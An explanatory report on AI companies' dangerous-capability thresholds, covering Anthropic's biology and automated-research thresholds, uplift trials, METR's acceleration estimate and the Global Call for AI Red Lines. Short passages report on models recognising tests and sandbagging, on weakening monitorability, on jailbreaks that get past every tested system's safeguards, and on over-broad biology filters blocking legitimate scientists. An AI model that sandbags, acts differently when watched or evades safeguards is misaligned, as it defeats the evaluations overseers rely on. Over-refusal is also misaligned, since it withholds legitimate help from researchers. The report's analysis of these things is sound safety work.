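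At its lower threshold, Anthropic applies its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections. Classifiers screen conversations for dangerous biological content, vetted users can get exemptions, and the company pays outsiders to find ways around the classifiers. For the higher threshold, Anthropic recommends that the whole industry protect its models well enough to stop well-resourced attackers. It thinks this would probably take security of roughly level 4 on a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. In its own plan, Anthropic promises only protections at least as strong as ASL-3.

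Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The policy requires outside review only when a model has passed the separate threshold for automated AI research and the report covering it is heavily redacted. A finding about biological weapons doesn't trigger a review, but a trust that helps govern the company can ask for one.

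### From a sentence to a test

Nobody can directly test whether a model helps people make a biological weapon, because the test would be illegal and could be disastrous. Companies have to test a related task instead. The policy leaves them to decide almost all the details, including who counts as having a basic background, how long participants get, what they may use without the model, and how much improvement is "significant".

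The easiest evidence to collect is a model's score on expert-level questions. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Expert virologists scored about 22% on questions in their own areas, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44%. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models "far surpassed PhD-level experts" in aspects of chemistry and biology, in the words of MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). A low score is fairly good evidence that a model can't help much, but a high score is harder to interpret, because a person who gets the right answer still has to do the laboratory work.

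In red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it would be. Unlike a fixed set of questions, this lets them follow up on a vague answer and notice an error that would ruin a whole plan. But others can't easily reproduce their judgements, and an expert may underestimate how much an explanation would help a beginner.

Uplift trials match the wording of the thresholds most closely. Researchers randomly assign people to groups, give one group a model, and compare the results. Anthropic ran one before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans against a rubric. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards.

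| Group | Average score | Compared with control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.7 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.5 times |

There were only about ten people in each group, so the exact ratios don't mean much. The ratios are also capped, because if the control group scores 25%, even a perfect plan can score only four times as much. The participants wrote plans but never had to carry them out.

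*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) tested practical laboratory work. In summer 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. The novices attempted five tasks that together represented a longer piece of dangerous work. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

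A third trial, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), returned to computer-based tasks. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they did better than experts on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison.

The two computer-based trials found large effects, while the laboratory trial found a small one or none. One explanation is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily get from a text. If tacit knowledge is the main barrier, written tests exaggerate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025) disagree in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, arguing that safety assessments which rely on tacit knowledge as a barrier may create a false sense of security. Their example is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives through complex chemistry.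 One determined person's success is weak evidence about how often novices would succeed, but the threshold concerns rare successes, which a trial with ordinary volunteers isn't designed to find.

The laboratory trial was also small. If 6.6% of people succeed on its main measure without help, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of that rate only about one time in four. The result makes a dramatic effect from the models of mid-2025 unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a smaller effect that is still important.

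### Who has to prove what

A hypothetical trial shows the same problem. Suppose 30 people work with a model and 30 without it, and the model truly raises the chance of success from 10% to 25%. On average, 3 people succeed without the model and 7 or 8 with it. Researchers usually call a difference significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. If 3 people succeed without the model, 10 must succeed with it for the difference to be significant, and usually fewer do. The trial would reach significance only about one time in three. To reach it four times in five, the researchers would need about 100 people in each group.

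If the policy requires safeguards only when a trial proves that the model helps, the company in this example would, two times out of three, release without safeguards a model that more than doubles the success rate. It could do this in good faith and truthfully report that it had found no significant uplift.

The opposite rule requires safeguards unless the trial rules out the danger, but a trial with 30 people per group can't rule it out even for a harmless model. If 3 people succeeded in each group, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about 15 percentage points, so the trial couldn't rule out a rise in the success rate from 10% to 25%. Whichever side has the burden of proof will usually fail to meet it with a small trial, so the policy's choice of which side bears it may matter more than the exact wording of the threshold.

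In 2025, companies generally took precautions when they were unsure whether a model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic had not concluded that Claude Opus 4 was past it, but activated its ASL-3 protections because it could no longer clearly rule out the risk, as it had for earlier models. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as having High biological capability, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. Google DeepMind took a similar approach to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August, after the model reached an early warning level. OpenAI applied the same reasoning to hacking a year later, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

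These decisions are the best evidence that company frameworks can work, because the companies accepted costs on the basis of uncertain results, before anyone had been hurt. But the companies made these decisions themselves, and a developer under more commercial pressure could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same results.

This caution mostly hinders honest scientists, because a filter that blocks a terrorist's question about a pathogen often blocks a vaccine researcher's too. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that Anthropic cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests the original filter was much too broad, although outsiders can't tell how much protection the change removed.

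### What a model did and what it could do

The main objection to capability tests is that they show what a model did on one occasion, while the threshold is about the most it can do. Testers may give it poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. Anthropic's policy page still includes a 2024 admission that some of its evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers (Anthropic, 2026). The company thought the risk of a serious underestimate was low.

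The result of an uplift trial also depends on how skilled the participants are at using the model. In the computer-based trial that found a fourfold improvement, the models often scored higher by themselves than the novices who were using them. More practised users would presumably get more out of the same models, and users will improve even if the models don't change.

A newer worry is that models recognise tests and might then behave better than usual or deliberately do worse, which researchers call sandbagging. Such behaviour may also be getting harder to catch. The UK AI Security Institute's post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests of models before release, several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind the post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill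 et al., 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's attempt to measure whether a model acts on its suspicion that it is being tested, not just whether it has one. Investigators looked at the model's internal states and judged whether it had treated a situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. Mythos 5.2 scored high on this in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema fairly criticizes Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of how the choices changed or by how much.

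These figures come from tests of behaviour and don't show that any model has hidden biological knowledge. A model acting to look good would have more reason to refuse a suspicious order than to fail a science exam. But biological tests are easy to recognise, and a model trained to be harmless might underperform on them without any plan to deceive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as one limitation of its case on misaligned models that they might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

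One reply is to leave a safety margin, so that the company acts well before a model reaches the dangerous level. Under Anthropic's original policy, tests were supposed to give a warning while a model was still a factor of six below that level in effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better training methods. In 2024 the company admitted that its tests in one area weren't designed to establish that margin, and that its techniques couldn't predict it with confidence. It used rough predictions instead. A margin is still worth having, but measuring it requires knowing how far the model is from the dangerous level.

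Outside testers can help because they have different methods and no product to release. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute has studied more than 30 frontier systems, including their abilities in chemistry and biology, and it also tests safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's experts took to find a universal, or general-purpose, jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The experts still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. The institute can also miss what a model hides from everyone, since outside testers mostly see the same behaviour as the company.

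Monitoring after release doesn't depend on the model's test results. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including biological cases. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that scientists used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development". The people involved used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Apart from one case of illicit distillation, Anthropic found no misuse of the stronger Fable and Mythos models, which could mean that their safeguards deterred people or that the monitoring missed something.

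The second possibility is plausible. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a setting meant for internal use switched off both the filters and the logging on the platforms where contractors rate the models' answers. The gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model with the new filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the firms that hired them had no screening that could have stopped even the less skilled attackers covered by the lower threshold.

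Anthropic then had a model search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk, nearly all from the company's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company was probably lucky, because the precautionary decision it had correctly made in May 2025 didn't fully take effect for eleven months.

### Anthropic's new wording

The August report also explained a change to the higher threshold, which covers new weapons. A model used to meet this threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, but now it must be able to "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic had made the change on May 26, in version 3.3 of the policy, to "better track the threat model of concern". A slightly later version, which Anthropic (2026) listed as current on December 2, has the same threshold.

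Under the new, much more exact wording, a model crosses the threshold if it lets a well-funded team do work, from design to use, that would otherwise require it to recruit one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes give hundreds as an example of that number, and describe a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top PhD programmes.

The new threshold is also harder to meet. The Next Web reports that Anthropic concluded its models may give relevant threat actors significant uplift but don't meet the new threshold. They might well have met the old one, going by the ordinary meaning of its wording. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, notes that Anthropic calls the change a clarification. That is hard to accept if the change affects which models meet the threshold.

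Still, there is a reasonable case for the change. "Significantly help" could eventually cover any good scientific assistant, since almost every such tool saves a research team time. A threshold that every new model crosses no longer distinguishes the unusually dangerous ones. A model that could replace a rare specialist would change who can make a new weapon.

The safeguards also seem to have changed less than the wording. *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk Thresholds Need Intermediate Warning Levels*, a gentic.news summary of a LessWrong post, reports that Anthropic introduced protections against both dangers even though it concluded that Mythos 5 met only the lower threshold.

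The post's main argument is that when a threshold is defined by a complete process, a company needs evidence about nearly every step to show that a model has crossed it, but needs only one step where the model is weak or the evidence is missing to show that it hasn't. Some evidence will always be missing because nobody can ethically run the whole process. This reverses the burden of proof that the 2025 decisions established, and the more exact wording makes the problem worse because it explicitly refers to end-to-end work.

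The proposed remedy is to keep the high threshold and add lower warning levels based on results a company can collect, such as how much time a team saves on a particular harmless substitute task or how often an expert has to correct the model. The company would commit to the numbers in advance. Its trials would still need enough participants, but a missing step would no longer be a reason to do nothing.

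thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that replacing scarce experts is a sensible main scenario but worries about looking only at that route. A model might, for instance, help a team past the one obstacle it couldn't overcome, without replacing any specialist. The post also gives Anthropic's estimates for a catastrophe with a new weapon. Each capable actor has a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt has a 1% to 10% chance of success, and a successful weapon has a 5% to 20% chance of use per decade. With ten such actors, multiplying these gives between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which is also the range that thezvi quotes. thezvi considers the chance of use far too low, especially for accidents. The top of the range is also 400 times the bottom, so even Anthropic's own estimates leave the size of the risk very uncertain.

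thezvi's broader complaint is about what a promise is for. If a model crosses a threshold but seems harmless, thezvi expects the company to change the threshold, and if a model stays below it but is obviously dangerous, to act as though it had crossed. Both could be good decisions. But the purpose of writing the condition in advance was to bind the company when it later had reasons to decide otherwise, and a company that can rewrite the condition has kept most of its discretion. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. No regulator or outside evaluator has to agree.

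## The automated AI research threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic has also rewritten its threshold for automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of AI researchers. On November 10, 2026, the company declared in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met this threshold, but its policy didn't require it to stop anything as a result.

Companies single out the ability to do AI research because it could make all the others arrive sooner. A model that is good at AI research can help build a better model, which can help build the next one. This is called recursive self-improvement when each system builds its own successor. Anthropic warns that this ability alone could speed up progress so much that all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Safeguards that take a year to build might then not be ready in time.

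### Two years of progress in one

In March 2025, Anthropic split its AI research threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher level if it could cause "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling". Effective scaling means growth in effective compute. If a company trains a model with three times the compute of its last one and methods three times as efficient, effective compute has grown ninefold.

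Anthropic defined "dramatic" as fitting two years of progress, at the average rate from 2018 to 2024, into one year. It estimated that rate at about 35-fold a year. Two years of growth at that rate compound to 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, so the threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth in a year.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "Critical" level if it brings about a generational improvement in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, such as four weeks instead of 20. This threshold is much harder to reach than Anthropic's doubling. It also has greater consequences, because OpenAI promised to halt development at that level until it had specified safeguards. OpenAI itself decides whether a model has reached the level and what the safeguards should be.

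Both thresholds depend on how fast the company is progressing, so no single test can show that a model has crossed either one. The company needs months of data or a forecast.

### The revisions of 2026

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the lower level. It admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced the policy entirely. The new version kept the measure of two years of progress in one year, with the same 2018–2024 baseline, but dropped the pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes that pledge as a binary trigger.

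Anthropic's first risk report under the new policy relied partly on a survey of how its staff used Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research was very low, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The survey was small, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

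In April, Anthropic had already clarified that "doubling the rate of progress" meant AI capabilities improving twice as fast, rather than each researcher getting twice as much done. Doubling the speed of capability improvement is harder, because a researcher who writes code twice as quickly still has to wait for experiments to run.

The current wording has been in force since July 8, and Anthropic's August risk report lists an updated threshold among the changes to the policy. There are now two ways to meet it. One is for models to be able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which has these conditions:

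- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the usual rate.
- The rate must be double both what Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest progress it has observed, over at least three model generations, without significant help from AI.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more compute, so that progress seems likely to speed up further.

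In the policy's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year because compute and efficiency each grow threefold. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth a year (9 × 9).

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best outside evidence on whether this has happened is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half people working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. The evaluators neither requested nor received access to Anthropic's unreleased models.

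Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025, scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

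That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR thought most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

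METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it by October 2026, but that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about the causes. One thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Another said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and now tried far more of them.

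In informal polls, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR considered this very loose evidence, but the figure isn't absurd. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much faster researchers would have to be for overall progress to double. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

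In the policy's example, training compute still grows threefold a year, so methods have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach 81-fold growth. Since 27 = 3 × 3 × 3, that is three years of improvement in one. Cotra uses a range of two to three years. Better methods come from both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and there is no extra computing power for experiments, researchers' work has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods, which is four to nine times. The easy ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace, so she estimates around ten times, though she calls this very uncertain.

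### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

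The reason is plausible, since describing how AI speeds up research could help competitors do the same. But it leaves outsiders with an estimate that could be as low as 1.1, which is hardly any acceleration, and they can't see the evidence behind METR's greater confidence.

The redactions also affected Anthropic's August risk report, which covered its models as of July 15. According to Brinsa, the public version described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The central estimate in the private version was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

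METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If the public report had included Anthropic's own doubt, readers would have known of this possibility about three months earlier.

### Whether the old threshold would have been crossed

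The 2025 wording compared progress with the average from 2018 to 2024, whereas METR compared it with March 2024 to October 2025, so a doubled pace by METR's measure isn't necessarily a doubled pace under the 2025 wording. METR's index also measures benchmark scores, which don't convert exactly into effective compute.

As a rough conversion, suppose the index rises by the same number of points each time effective compute doubles. The yearly growth in effective compute then depends on how fast it was growing before the acceleration. For the size of the acceleration, the table uses METR's central estimate of 2, along with 1.3 and 3, which wouldn't have surprised METR. Two of the baseline growth rates combine Epoch AI's estimate of fivefold yearly growth in training compute with efficiency gains discussed earlier. The old threshold was roughly 1,000-fold growth.

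| Yearly growth before the acceleration | At 1.3 times the pace | At 2 times | At 3 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9-fold (example in the July 2026 policy) | 17-fold | 81-fold | 729-fold |
| 15-fold (5-fold compute, 3-fold efficiency) | 34-fold | 225-fold | 3,375-fold |
| 35-fold (Anthropic's estimate for 2018–2024) | 102-fold | 1,225-fold | about 43,000-fold |
| 50-fold (5-fold compute, 10-fold efficiency) | 162-fold | 2,500-fold | 125,000-fold |

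At METR's central estimate, Anthropic would have crossed the old threshold only if its effective compute had already been growing about 35-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold, efficiency would have had to improve about sevenfold. Anson Ho's best guess of tenfold would be enough, but his range of twofold to fiftyfold includes values that would not. With the policy's ninefold example, even three times the earlier pace would fall short.

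It is unclear whether the July wording is easier to meet, because the policy doesn't specify whose progress counts. Replacing the average rate with the fastest sustained rate is stricter if the years from 2018 to 2024 count towards that rate, because the fastest stretch of a period can't be slower than its average. If only Anthropic's own recent models count, the baseline could be lower. Brinsa notes that Anthropic may have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger.

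The same estimate would clearly fall short of OpenAI's Critical level, which requires about five times the 2024 pace. So if two companies were doing research at the same speed, one could have crossed its own threshold while the other had not.

### The declaration of November 10

Anthropic warned in a November 2 filing that it "may imminently meet" its definition (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). After reading METR's assessment, Cotra thought Anthropic already had. Eight days after the first warning, Anthropic filed an amendment declaring the threshold met. It based the decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*), and expressly not on what it had observed from current models.

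The day before, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, had said that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that this is compatible with the filing, since the system card is about one model and the filing is about where research is heading. The policy counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. This is sensible for a danger that could grow quickly, because waiting for proof would mean waiting until progress had already sped up.

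But the main duty attached to the threshold, outside review of heavily redacted risk reports, applies only once a model has crossed it. Anthropic must then ask for public comments within 30 days and give at least one reviewer a nearly complete copy of the report. Under a strict reading of the rule, a declaration about future models doesn't trigger this review, because no current model has crossed the threshold.

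The policy also lists what Anthropic plans to do at this threshold, although a footnote says that the list only summarises commitments made elsewhere:

- carry out ambitious research projects on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- keep full logs of critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or models
- assess systematically how its models behave, and test the methods used to do so
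- find weaknesses in its own safeguards better than the outsiders it pays to look for them
- publish risk reports on all of this, with outside review

Anthropic had begun or finished some of this work before the declaration. It had launched the security projects by April. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic completed the goal on finding weaknesses by October 6, after building an automated system and comparing the system with its bug bounty programmes. The comparison covered the filters against biological weapons, so it shows little about the risks of automated research.

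The next risk report is due by February 2027, six months after the August one. The November 2 filing also said that Anthropic had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight and understanding, even if that became possible. According to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, the company was considering a policy change to keep humans in control, but it had published no new version by December 2.

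Its recommendations for the whole industry are much more demanding. At this threshold, a developer should be able to show that even attackers backed by leading states couldn't use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also be able to show that no insider, including its chief executive, could do so, and that its models are unlikely to cause one by themselves. Anthropic hasn't promised to meet these standards if other developers don't. OpenAI's framework would require a halt at its own, higher threshold, but OpenAI hasn't had to apply that promise, so nobody knows how it would.

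### Learning or retreat

Of these revisions, the changes to the definition can best be described as learning. The April clarification ruled out a looser reading under which the threshold might have been met long before November, and the July version defines a doubling much more precisely. METR's criticism in May also shows why a threshold should cover partial automation, which the acceleration test does.

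Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains that the company originally saw its thresholds both as limits on itself and as moments when it could use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act. In February 2026, it gave up the idea of pausing alone, and an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". By its own account, the company retreated because of competition, although that may still have been the right decision.

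*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, argues that people had misunderstood the old promise. Anthropic could always revise its policy, and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. This is a fair defence against the charge that it broke its word, but it also means the promise was always weakest when it mattered most, with a competitor close behind. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders did think the company had broken a commitment, and that some concluded no company's safety promises were worth anything.

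GovAI would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make commitments it won't keep, but it worries that others will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

Anthropic's November declaration gives both sides some support. The company declared a threshold met when its own measurements were ambiguous, as a cautious company should. But caution was easier because the declaration had so few consequences. Under the 2025 policy, the same declaration could have delayed a product, and the company would have had a strong reason to keep treating 1.97 as short of 2. The timing may also have helped, since investors can read a claim of faster research as a warning or as a sales pitch.

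### What counts as AI doing AI research

If any AI contribution to building the next model counts as recursive self-improvement, every leading company crossed that threshold some time ago. For example, an engineer might ask a coding agent to improve the software that feeds data to the chips during training, and training runs might finish 10% sooner. The agent has helped to build the next model, but ordinary programming tools also do this, and nobody calls them self-improving. A stricter definition could require an AI system to build its successor with no human help, but a company could then get most of the acceleration from AI without ever crossing the threshold.

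*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) asks what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. METR's findings don't settle the question. METR mostly found AI helping people with research, with early signs of more independent work in some parts of training. Anthropic's acceleration test measures the total pace of progress, so nobody has to decide whether a coding agent counts as self-improvement. But someone still has to work out how much of that pace is due to AI, and METR's 80% figure is a subjective estimate that outsiders can't check.

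Simpler measures can mislead. The amount of code AI writes is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of research progress, as a discussion of a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa of METR explains. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and the other half can't go any faster, even instant coding can at most double their output. Researchers may also use the extra code to test more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

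Full replacement of the research staff is a clearer threshold, but it would be reached very late. Anthropic acknowledges that adding earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements may be sensible. It had one in 2025, the ability to automate entry-level research, but the current policy no longer includes it. Restoring a similar threshold would help, because with several thresholds, less would depend on whether a single uncertain estimate was just above or just below 2.

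### Risk before release

A dangerous model usually has to be released or stolen before it can do much harm, but a model that speeds up AI research has its effect inside the company, even if nobody else uses it. A review before release can therefore come too late, as can duties that start at release, such as SB 53's transparency report.

Unreleased models also provide much of the evidence. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue for a single jump with no lasting change of pace. The newer internal models made that explanation much less likely. METR could compare them with the released models by using the date each became available to most employees.

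Anthropic's policy partly covers internal use. Its risk reports must include any model it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research, and any unreleased model that it finds poses significantly greater risks from automated research or misalignment than those in earlier reports. The August report covered one unreleased model, called Model 2. Between reports, if Anthropic determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when the company makes that determination, so a slow or lenient assessment delays publication.

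The delays also matter more as research speeds up. METR published its review of the August report 113 days after the end of the period the report covered. If Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, they improved as much in those 113 days as they previously would have in about seven and a half months.

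## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

Anthropic could rewrite its thresholds without anyone else's agreement. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, an open letter that campaigners launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no company could change by itself. By early December 2026, governments had produced declarations and proposals but no agreement.

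### What the Call asks for

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a statement of only a few paragraphs, warns of engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation, mass unemployment and a loss of human control. It urges governments to agree on red lines that are "clear and verifiable" and have "robust enforcement mechanisms". It says the agreement should build on existing international frameworks and company commitments, so that every developer of advanced AI is held to the same thresholds.

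Two non-profit organisations, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the campaign. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, reported more than 200 prominent individuals and 50 organisations as signatories at the launch. The campaign now lists more than 90 organisations and 300 individuals, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton, signed as individuals. The Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did not. The most senior politicians on the list, such as Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia, are former presidents, so they can't commit their governments to red lines.

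The Call itself doesn't specify any red lines. The campaign lists ten examples on its website but endorses none in particular, and leaves the definitions to future talks between scientists and diplomats. It is almost as noncommittal about enforcement. It suggests a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Leaving these questions open probably made it easier for people with very different views to sign.

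The Call also combines two conflicting ideas of what a red line is. The campaign defines red lines as prohibitions that hold "under any circumstances", but the precedents it cites include the Seoul commitments and OpenAI's Critical level, which both allow a developer to continue once it has good enough safeguards. A treaty of absolute bans would be very different from one of conditional thresholds, and the Call could be used to support either.

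### The Beijing statement

An earlier group of scientists was more specific. In March 2024, Western and Chinese researchers met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI ‘Red Lines’* names the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the signatories of the resulting statement, along with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Andrew Yao, one of China's leading computer scientists. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) has five lines:

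- Replication and improvement: no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create a system as capable as itself, unless people explicitly approve and help.
- Power seeking: no system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Weapons: no system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions.
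- Cyberattacks: no system should be able to carry out, by itself, attacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
- Deception: no system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could or would cross the other four lines.

The red line on deception helps keep tests for the other red lines reliable, because a model that can hide its abilities could pass them all. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception prohibit models from having the capability at all, while the line on power seeking prohibits only the behavior.

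The scientists wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. Countries would get access to global markets only if an international audit found that their rules met international standards. Developers would have to show convincingly that their systems wouldn't cross the red lines. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, the group presented its proposal to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic. The Global Call came 18 months later, with many more signatories and a deadline, but much less detail.

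### Uses, behaviours and capabilities

The campaign sorts its examples into uses, meaning what people may do with AI, and behaviours, which it explains as what AI systems "can do". The second category combines behaviours with capabilities. It helps to treat capabilities as a third category, because a system can have an ability without ever using it.

| Kind of red line | Example | Whom it binds | Evidence needed |
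|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons | The government or organisation using the system | How the system fits into the chain of command, and who really decides |
| Behaviour | A system copying itself without permission | The developer, and whoever runs the system | Tests of what the system does when it has the chance, and logs of what it has done |
| Capability | Meaningful help with weapons of mass destruction | The developer | Trials of how much better people do with the system than without it |

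A ban on a use does not restrict the technology itself. The same model could summarise intelligence reports legally and launch missiles illegally, so testing the model would reveal little, and an inspector would have to examine the armed forces instead. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by members of an expert council that includes Stuart Russell, expects governments to enforce such bans mostly by punishing violations afterwards. For bans on AI behaviours, it suggests combining penalties with design requirements that apply before release. Punishment afterwards is a poor remedy for a nuclear launch, so some bans on uses also need inspection in advance.

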